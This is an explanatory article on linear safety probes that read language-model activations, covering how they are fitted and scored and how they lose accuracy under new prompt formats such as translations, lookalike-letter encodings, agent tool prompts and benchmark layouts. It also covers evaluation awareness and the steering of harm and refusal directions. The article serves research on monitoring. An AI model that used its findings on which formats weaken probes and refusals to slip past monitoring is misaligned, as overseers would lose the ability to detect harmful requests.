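# When a model still refuses but its safety probe responds less: testing probes across prompt formats

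## Safety probes, refusals and prompt formats

A safety probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how harmful a request is. It takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Some probes have reached production systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to a slower, more compute-intensive classifier. It also scores the model's reply as it appears, whereas simpler probes score only the request, before the model has written anything.

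A request's prompt format is everything about its presentation other than its content, including the template, any wrapper text, tool definitions, the encoding and the language. People fit a probe on prompts in one format (the training format) and eventually use it on requests in a new one. The model may still refuse harmful requests in the new format while the probe responds to them only weakly. Interpreting this result requires some knowledge of how probe scores and refusal counts are produced, because a change of format can affect them quite differently.

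### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a fragment of a long one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), has 28 layers, and each vector contains 3,584 numbers.

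The residual stream is the vector that passes through the layers at one token position. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes it as a running sum of the outputs of all previous layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) explains that two modules in each layer add to this sum. The attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information gathered at a single position. For most safety probes, an activation is the residual stream at one layer and one position.

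Information in these models flows only forwards along the text, so only the last position can contain information from the whole prompt. Researchers often apply probes there.

Chat models take their input in a fixed format called the chat template. It puts one marker before the user's turn, another after it, and usually a third to open the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. So the last token of a chat prompt normally belongs to the template and is the same for every request. Attention must carry any information about harm from the request to that token before a probe can detect it there. A new format can therefore disturb a probe even when the wording of the request stays the same. A different ending changes which token the probe reads, and extra text earlier in the prompt adds other information that attention can carry to that token.

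### How to fit a probe

The raw material is a set of prompts with labels, harmful or benign. The experimenter runs each prompt through the model once, records the activation *x* at a chosen layer and position, and looks for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. A common method is logistic regression, which learns one weight per coordinate and an offset. The probe score is then

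*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* · *x* means multiplying each coordinate of the activation by its weight and adding up the products. A higher score means more apparent harm. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into an estimated probability, so that a score of 0 corresponds to one half and a score of +2 to about 88%.

The difference of class means is cruder and often nearly as good. With *m*₁ as the mean activation over harmful prompts and *m*₀ as the mean over benign ones, the direction is

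*w* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

and the division only scales it to length one. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted such directions from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts per model and picked the layer on 100 further prompts.

Tsatsos stresses that, with either method, the score changes only when the activation moves along *w*. In a real model, *w* is one direction among thousands. In a simple example with two coordinates, *w* = (1, 0) and no offset, an activation of (3, 1) scores 3. A format change that moves the activation to (3, 5) leaves the score at 3, while one that moves it to (1, 1) lowers the score to 1.

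The direction a probe finds can depend heavily on which tokens it reads. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of raw text with no template, while *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* uses only the last prompt token. Llorente-Saguer compared two reading rules on the same chat prompts, one taking the last token and the other taking the maximum over the content tokens. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from benign prompts well. It is therefore risky to treat any one probe's direction as *the* representation of harm in the model.

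A probe can also learn a shortcut from its training prompts. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the benign ones almost never did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation separated them almost perfectly. He stripped the punctuation before fitting anything.

The last choice is the threshold, the score above which the probe flags a request. The default for logistic regression is zero, but for deployment it makes more sense to fix the false alarm rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real chat logs. A threshold chosen on one dataset often works poorly on another. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. The same thresholds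 caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores +4, +2, +1 and −1, and four benign requests the scores +1.5, −2, −3 and −4. With a threshold of 0, it flags three of the four harmful requests (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the four benign requests (a false-positive rate of 25%).

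AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The eight requests form 16 harmful–benign pairs. The harmful request scores higher in 14 of them, and the benign request at +1.5 scores higher in the other two, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

If a new format subtracts 3 from every score, the ranking does not change and the AUROC is still 0.875. But only one harmful request still scores above zero, so the detection rate drops to 25% and the false-positive rate drops to zero. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold. For the same reason, AUROC is a poor guide to deployment. Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.94 for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that reads text, but a detection rate of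 only 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Someone who says that a probe "responds less" in a new format may mean its AUROC, detection rate, false-positive rate or mean score, and these do not always change together.

### How to count refusals

Searching a model's replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot" is an easy way to detect refusals, but it misses many. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. It did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier.

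Most recent work therefore uses a language model as the judge. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave GPT-5 mini the request and the response and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Karne drew eight responses per prompt, had judges label each one as complied, refused or deflected, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The "deflected" label covers responses that neither refuse nor comply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also distinguishes failing to refuse from complying, by labeling refusal and harm in the response separately.

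Judges are also sensitive to format, which matters a lot when format is being tested. A model that receives an encoded request sometimes repeats the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count such repetition as refusal, and when they submitted only the encoded text as the response, the judge labeled all 1,500 items as refusals. A judge's reliability can also vary by language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used one judge across six languages, and native speakers of the five Indic languages checked its labels. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in four of those languages but was 0.56 in Telugu.

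Even with a sound judge, the refusal count varies between identical runs. When Zhang and colleagues reran the same conditions with random sampling switched off, 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, so a difference of one or two refusals in a hundred may be noise.

The probe score is continuous, but each response is counted only as a refusal or not. A drop in the score from +5 to +1 is therefore visible, while a refusal counts the same whether the model was close to complying or would never have complied. Repeated sampling recovers some of the gradation, since eight responses can contain anywhere from zero to eight refusals, but it does not help when the model refuses all eight times in both formats.

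### Kinds of format change

The chat template is also a prompt format. For four small models, Llorente-Saguer fitted separate last-token directions to bare prompts and to the same prompts inside the template. The average detection rate at 1% false positives was 69% on bare prompts and 91% inside the template. These figures measure how well a probe can work at the last token when it is fitted to each format, but they don't show whether a probe fitted to one format would work on the other.

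Wrapper text is any text placed around a request, such as an instruction to decode what follows. It often arrives together with an encoding, such as one that swaps letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, so two things change at once. Zhang and colleagues separated the two changes by running three versions of each request: plain text, the wrapper around plain text, and the wrapper around encoded text. Their lookalike letters also roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per character, although the text looks nearly the same to a person.

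Translating a request changes nearly every token but preserves its meaning. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tests probes on this kind of change by fitting them on English prompts only and then scoring prompts in other languages without refitting.

When a model works as an agent, its prompt contains a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and a structured specification, or schema, of each tool. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, added these pieces one at a time and scored the same requests with a direction they had fitted on chat prompts. They call it a refusal direction because steering a model along such a direction can induce or suppress refusal, but it is computed in the same way as a difference-of-means probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.927 in plain chat, 0.933 with the role description, 0.891 with the role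 description and instructions, and 0.740 with all three pieces.

Agent prompts are also much longer than chat prompts, and length alone could impair a probe. Pan and colleagues tested this by padding the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the full agent prompt. With this padding, the AUROC was 0.916, so length explains very little of the fall to 0.740 in that model.

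In the same experiment, refusals fell from 58% of harmful requests in chat to 3% in the agent format. When refusals and the probe's response both fall, something has clearly gone wrong with the model's safety. The result is harder to interpret when the probe responds less but the model still refuses.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. An auditor fits a probe on plain chat prompts and flags every request that scores above 0. She then sends the same 100 harmful requests to the model in plain chat and in a new format, without refitting the probe.

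| | Plain chat | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refused by the model | 100 | 98 |
| Flagged by the probe | 98 | 75 |
| Mean probe score | +3 | +1 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lost flags and the lower mean reflect the same shift in scores. A mean of +3 is two standard deviations above the threshold, so if the scores are normally distributed, about 98% of requests clear it. A mean of +1 is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above the threshold, so about 75% do.

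The refusal count has barely changed, and the difference might disappear on a rerun. In the new format, the probe fails to flag 25 requests and the model fails to refuse two, so the model refused at least 23 of the requests that the probe missed.

If a model still refuses in a new prompt format but its safety probe responds less, refusal in that format may no longer depend on whatever the probe measures. Evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately makes this more plausible. But the probe was not trained on the new format, so its weaker response could reflect either a change in how the model recognises harm or a poorer fit to a model that recognises harm as well as before.

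## How well safety probes carry over to new data and new formats

Probes often do worse on unfamiliar prompts, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Researchers call prompts out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from a classifier's training data, for example in format. Most experiments test probes on another dataset, which changes the topics, writers and format together. A few change only the format, and these are most relevant to a probe that responds less in a new format.

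### Failures on unseen harmful prompts

Some of the worst results come from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate harmful prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Each probe used the last layer's representation of the last token. The harmful prompts came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

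The researchers then applied the probes, without refitting them, to another collection of ordinary instructions (Dolly) and to two collections of only harmful requests (HarmBench and AdvBench). The table gives the share of prompts the probes labeled correctly, from the worst of the seven models to the best.

| Harmful prompts in training | Held-out prompts from the training collections | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
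|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Probes on larger models did not carry over better to new data. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught 13% of the HarmBench requests, while the one on Llama 3.1 8B caught 29%. The choice of layer made only a moderate difference. On three of the models, probes from the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of the AdvBench requests.

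### A lost ranking or a shift in the scores

HarmBench and AdvBench have no benign prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is its detection rate at the threshold it learned in training. A low rate may mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, or only that all the scores have dropped. A new threshold would fix only the second problem.

Tsatsos tested the probes' thresholds and their ranking on the same prompts, and the ranking carried over better. The thresholds from XSTest missed most of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but the same probes ranked those prompts above benign prompts that merely sound harmful with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84. At the default threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones. The ranking was therefore far from perfect, but the misses at the XSTest thresholds alone would have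 suggested that almost nothing had carried over.

The Dolly figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that their results reflect more than a uniform shift in scores. Their table gives the percentage of prompts labelled correctly, so 90% on Dolly means that the probe flagged 10% of benign prompts. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's benign prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Subtracting the same amount from every score cannot put benign prompts ahead of harmful ones. For example, the probe on Gemma 3 27B trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

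This is still weaker evidence than an AUROC within one writing style would be. Dolly and HarmBench differ in style as well as in harm, and the style difference may have raised the scores of one and lowered those of the other. The probes might have ranked a HarmBench request above a benign request written in the same style.

### Cues in the wording

Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful training prompts. They first tried naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences. It labeled between 84% and 100% of held-out prompts from the training collections correctly, and usually more than 95%. The harmful and benign prompts came from different collections, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to tell them apart. A probe's 99% accuracy on such data is therefore poor evidence that it detects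 harm. The naive Bayes results cover only familiar data, so they don't establish that the two classifiers rely on the same cues.

In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones but kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes fitted on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to remove the instruction-like phrasing, and the probes labeled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as benign.

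These results are strong evidence that phrasing affected the scores, but weaker evidence that harm did not. A probe could score every bomb request higher than its bread version and still flag both, if both scores are above the threshold. GPT-4o was also told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some of the cleaned prompts may be odd text that no user would write.

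The paraphrasing test is also incomplete, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless, cleaned prompts but not the original harmful ones. A probe that responds only to phrasing would label the harmless paraphrases as benign, and so would a probe that responds to both phrasing and harm. Harmful paraphrases would distinguish the two, because only a probe with some sensitivity to harm would still flag them.

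Probes can also rely on alarming words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest so that alarming words could not give the label away. On types of XSTest prompt not used in training, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier fell to 0.64, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. With better training data, the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, but part of their advantage was specific to XSTest.

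When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly and almost never mistook an ordinary instruction for a harmful one. So these models could recognise the harm that the probes had missed. But that information may not have been available to the probes, because the question was part of the prompt and may have caused the model to compute something it otherwise would not.

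*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) provides some evidence that asking a model to classify its input makes the activations for malicious and benign inputs easier to separate across datasets, largely regardless of which criterion the prompt names. The text around a request can therefore make a probe's task easier as well as harder.

### Better transfer from matched training prompts

The most favourable large study is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). Its probes target high-stakes interactions, meaning those in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests, since it can include a patient asking for medical advice as well as someone asking how to launder money.

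With their training data, a probe could gain much less from recognising the source of a prompt than with the data of Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 prompts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible. The prompts varied in language, length, tone and style within both classes, and the researchers removed those in which telltale words were too prominent. Vocabulary still differed enough between the classes for a word-count classifier to label 88.9% of the training data correctly.

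The probes were also accurate on six outside datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B. The datasets included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, transcripts with tool use, and harmful requests. A classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse on the same datasets.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. On the outside data, the probabilities the probes gave were also mostly too low compared with the GPT-4o labels, so a threshold carried over from training would miss more high-stakes cases than you would expect from the AUROC.

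The test was also easier than real traffic in some respects, since McKenzie and colleagues discarded prompts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts and labeled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human reviewers mostly agreed with its labels. The probes' average score was also better than their result on the mental health posts, where they did worse than almost all of the language-model classifiers.

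The probes' success may come partly from how they process a prompt. The best one learned how much weight to give each token and combined information from the whole text. A probe that used only the last token, the kind Wang and colleagues used, consistently performed poorly.

To estimate how much the mismatch between training and test data hurt the probe's performance, McKenzie and colleagues took the probe trained on synthetic prompts and trained it further on a few labeled examples from the same sources as the test data. As few as 32 examples clearly improved it, and with more it outperformed the best language-model classifier. Training on the new examples alone worked less well, even with 256 of them. So the probe had learned something useful from the synthetic prompts, but it missed a substantial part of the available signal until it was trained on prompts of the new kind.

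Even this probe was easy to mislead with handwritten examples. It classified a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Its score for a request about harassing people in the street fell when the same request came after a harmless one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

### Changing the format and keeping the content

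Translation is one of the cleaner ways to change a prompt's format. In a five-week project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets of McKenzie and colleagues into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data, and applied the probes without retraining them. The mean AUROC fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic training prompts to natural text had caused a much larger drop, between 6% and 13%.

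These figures are AUROCs, so an old threshold might not work in Indonesian. The original training set also contained English, French, German and Hindi, which may have helped. McKenzie and colleagues had fitted probes on one language, length, tone or style at a time, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote separate prompts for each variation, so they didn't compare the same request across formats.

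A more troubling result comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers have cited probes as evidence that models have this ability. But tests usually come from benchmarks with a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, while ordinary users write more freely, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated purpose from format by pairing each purpose with each format.

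Two of the four groups were easy to find. One was questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the other was real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For ordinary use in a benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluation in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

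The probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token. Standard training used only the benchmark questions and the unaltered ShareGPT prompts, as in earlier work. Paired training used all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that the layer 24 probes classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | True purpose | Format | Standard training | Paired training |
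|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After standard training, the probe sorted prompts almost entirely by layout. The results at other layers were nearly identical.

Devbunova ruled out several other explanations. The ShareGPT prompts had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected 1,076 ShareGPT prompts with a matching distribution of lengths. Rewriting ShareGPT prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure led to almost no errors. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, which made the effect look smaller. Removing these raised the error rate from 55–70% to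 about 94%.

The failure after standard training is convincing, but the success of paired training is less convincing because the probe had seen examples of all four groups, including rewritten prompts, and Devbunova tested it on held-out examples from the same groups. The 7.2% is therefore little evidence of how the probe would handle a format absent from training. The MuTual turns are also a rough stand-in for evaluation, as Devbunova acknowledges, and the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. The experiment does show, for one model, that a linear probe can sort these groups correctly when detecting the layout no longer helps it fit the training data.

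A safety probe could fail in the same way if most of its harmful training prompts are blunt one-line instructions and its benign ones are varied. It may then give a low score to a harmful request in an elaborate format because the request looks like the benign examples.

Adding an instruction is another kind of format change, and it can affect what the model does with a text as well as how the text looks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to separate true statements from false ones. In one condition, the model received a bare statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." In another, it received the same statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:".

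In the early and middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions fitted on bare statements had little in common with those fitted on the versions with the instruction, and for simple facts the two were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted on bare statements had lower AUROC on the versions with the instruction, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the task and layer. The loss was sharp at particular layers for simple facts, consistently large for statements that involved counting cities in a list, and more modest for arithmetic.

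Each probe reads the last token, which is a full stop in one format and a colon in the other. Poulis and colleagues therefore replaced the colon with a full stop and found consistent results in the layers where the model represents truth clearly. They also tried several differently worded instructions, and the directions for these were closely aligned. Being asked to judge a statement seems to have mattered more than the exact wording of the request.

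The instruction also improved some kinds of transfer. Without it, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements of fact. When both training and test prompts contained an instruction, the mean AUROC was 0.96.

In the same study, test scores on familiar data gave no indication of which layers would be safe to choose for new data. Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when Poulis and colleagues applied them to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. The probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, because at those layers they depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

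Probes for truth and evaluation awareness are only analogous to probes for harm. The tool experiment by Pan and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it used harmful requests. The full agent prompt lowered the AUROC in that experiment, so the probe's ranking of requests itself got worse.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what their probes detect, what changes between training and testing, and how the researchers measure success.

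| Study | Target of the probe | Change | Same content in both conditions? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, unseen collections | Harmful requests | Dataset | No | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
| Wang and colleagues, cleaned prompts | Harmful requests | Harmful words replaced | No, but same phrasing | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
| Tsatsos | Harmful requests | Dataset | No | AUROC and fixed thresholds |
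| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes interactions | Synthetic to outside data | No | AUROC |
| Wiryadi | High-stakes interactions | Language | Yes | AUROC |
| Devbunova | Evaluation or ordinary use | Benchmark layout | Mostly; rewriting adds answer options | Share classified as evaluation |
| Poulis and colleagues | Truth of a statement | Instruction | Yes | AUROC |
| Pan and colleagues | Harmful requests | Agent prompt | Yes | AUROC |

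Training data probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and benign prompts from separate sources, while McKenzie and colleagues used matched pairs. This contrast gives the explanation some support, but the studies also differ in their targets, models and probes. Devbunova's comparison is better evidence because it changed the training mix while keeping the model, layer and type of classifier the same. It does not show how many formats a probe must be trained on to handle a new one.

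The studies also use different measures. The two most favourable results, on high-stakes interactions and on Indonesian, are AUROCs, while the worst failures are error rates at a fixed threshold. Some of the apparent conflict would probably disappear if all the studies reported both, but not all of it, since AUROC also fell substantially for Pan and colleagues and in some of the truth experiments.

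Results also depend on which benign prompts the test includes. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions, but about a third of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tested only on Alpaca, the probes would have looked ready for use. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test sets, while OR-Bench is full of prompts designed to be confusing, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on their test sets isn't necessarily much better than one with 0.70 on OR-Bench.

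Translation did little harm to probe performance, a formal tone did almost none, and adding a role description to a chat prompt did not change the AUROC of Pan and colleagues' direction. Multiple-choice layouts, requests to judge a statement, and tool specifications had larger effects. These may alter the activations more because they give the model a different task, or at least a different form of answer to prepare. That explanation is a guess from a handful of experiments on mostly small models, and no one has compared all these changes with a single probe.

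A change of format can reduce a probe's performance more than a change of model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved specially constructed probes between models, and the probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. By the same calculation, Pan and colleagues' direction kept 56% in the full agent prompt, on the model it came from.

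## What steady refusal with a weaker probe score could mean

A probe can lose much of its accuracy in a new format while the model's refusals hardly change. Zhang and colleagues found this combination in their experiment with lookalike letters. Their four models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, refused 91% to 99% of the encoded harmful requests. The researchers fitted a harm direction on plain text and tested it on encoded versions of held-out requests. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than on plain text in every model.

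The encoding might have degraded the models' representation of harm, or left it intact while refusal depended on something else. Zhang and colleagues thought the figures suggested degradation but did not claim it, because they had only 100 requests of each kind and had not intervened on the activations. Developers could address degradation with more or better safety training, but if the representation is intact and refusal doesn't depend on it, they would need to repair the link between the two.

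There are at least four other explanations, and several could be true at once.

### Six explanations and their predictions

The probe may have learned surface features of the training format. Wang and colleagues' probes relied heavily on phrasing, and Devbunova's relied on layout. If a new format removes such a cue, the score falls even though the model detects the harm as well as before. You can test this in the training format alone, where the probe should also do badly on harmful requests phrased like the benign ones.

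Another possibility is that the new format lowers every score by the same amount. In the auditor's invented example, the mean score on harmful requests fell from +3 in plain chat to +1 in the new format. Suppose benign requests had a mean of −6 in plain chat. If the new format lowers every score by 2, their mean falls to −8 and the score gap (the harmful mean minus the benign mean) is still 9. Lowering the threshold by 2 would then correct for the shift.

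Alternatively, the format may weaken the model's own representation of harm but leave enough of it for refusal. The benign mean would then stay near −6, and the score gap would shrink from 9 to 7. The auditor can't distinguish this from a general shift because she tested only harmful requests. AUROC wouldn't help her much either, since the two groups of scores barely overlap and AUROC would be above 0.999 in both cases.

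There is some evidence that the strength of the harm signal depends on the format. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a multilingual model. The direction's length was 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indic languages, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Refusal also varied across these languages, so this is not a case of steady refusal.

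The harm signal could also be just as strong but appear at a different token or along a different direction, where the probe doesn't measure it. The choice of layer may affect how likely this is. In the same multilingual model, a classifier identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. A safety probe in the middle layers would probably receive fairly similar activations in every language, while one at layer 18 would receive very different ones.

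Refusal may also depend on a separate quantity that the probe does not measure. In that case, the harm signal could really fade and lower the probe's score without affecting refusal.

Lastly, the model may refuse requests in a given format regardless of their content. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of benign requests written in lookalike letters, so its refusals of harmful requests in that format are no evidence that it detected the harm.

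The table gives the results that each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Old probe in the new format | Probe refitted on the new format | Refusal of benign requests | Other expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | AUROC and score gap fall | Recovers | Unchanged | The old probe also fails in the training format when cue and harm come apart |
| Shifted scores | AUROC and score gap unchanged | No better at ranking than the old probe | Unchanged | Benign scores move as far as harmful ones |
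| Signal elsewhere | AUROC and score gap fall | Recovers, perhaps only at another token or layer | Unchanged | The old probe works in the training format even without surface cues |
| Weaker harm signal | Score gap shrinks; AUROC falls if the groups overlap | Stays below the training-format level at every token and layer | Little change | Refusals fail first on requests with the lowest scores |
| Separate refusal quantity | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Little change | Among harmful requests, the score does not predict refusal |
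| Refusal of the format | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Rises sharply | The model refuses harmful and benign requests about equally often |

Refusal of benign requests is the easiest of these to check, because it doesn't require access to activations. Refitting the probe takes more work and can mislead, since the refitted probe might succeed by learning a surface cue of the new format.

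Refusal may depend on a different quantity from the one the probe measures. This explanation is the hardest to test from scores alone, because it is consistent with almost any probe result. The reasons to take it seriously come mainly from experiments on how models represent harmfulness and refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The central study is *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Only the chat template's closing markers lie between the two tokens, so both can contain information from the entire request.

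The researchers first deleted the closing markers from prompts containing harmful AdvBench instructions. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. Some refusals therefore depended on a few tokens that carry no content. But the models still refused most of the instructions, and a prompt without closing markers is an unfamiliar format, so the drop does not prove that the models decide to refuse at those tokens.

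The next experiment looked at what each position represents. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could track either harm or refusal. The informative cases are the exceptions, meaning harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mean activation of refused harmful requests, *μ*₁, and of accepted harmless requests, *μ*₀. They then computed, for the activation *h* of each exception,

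*c* = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₀)

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive *c* means that the exception looks more like a refused harmful request. The average results were opposite at the two tokens.

| Requests | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
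| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations grouped mainly by harm at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the prompt, though on Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all three models.

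The exceptions came from slightly different sources than the other requests, so differences between the prompts could explain some of the contrast. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers also took accepted harmful requests from Sorry-Bench. For the instruction token, they could also use requests that a model accepted only without the closing markers.

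The researchers used differences of means between these groups to compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. On Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they point the same way. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

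### The reply-inversion test

Because both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question after each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the answer was yes and "No" otherwise. "No" is the kind of word that starts a refusal, but here it means the request is harmless.

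For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

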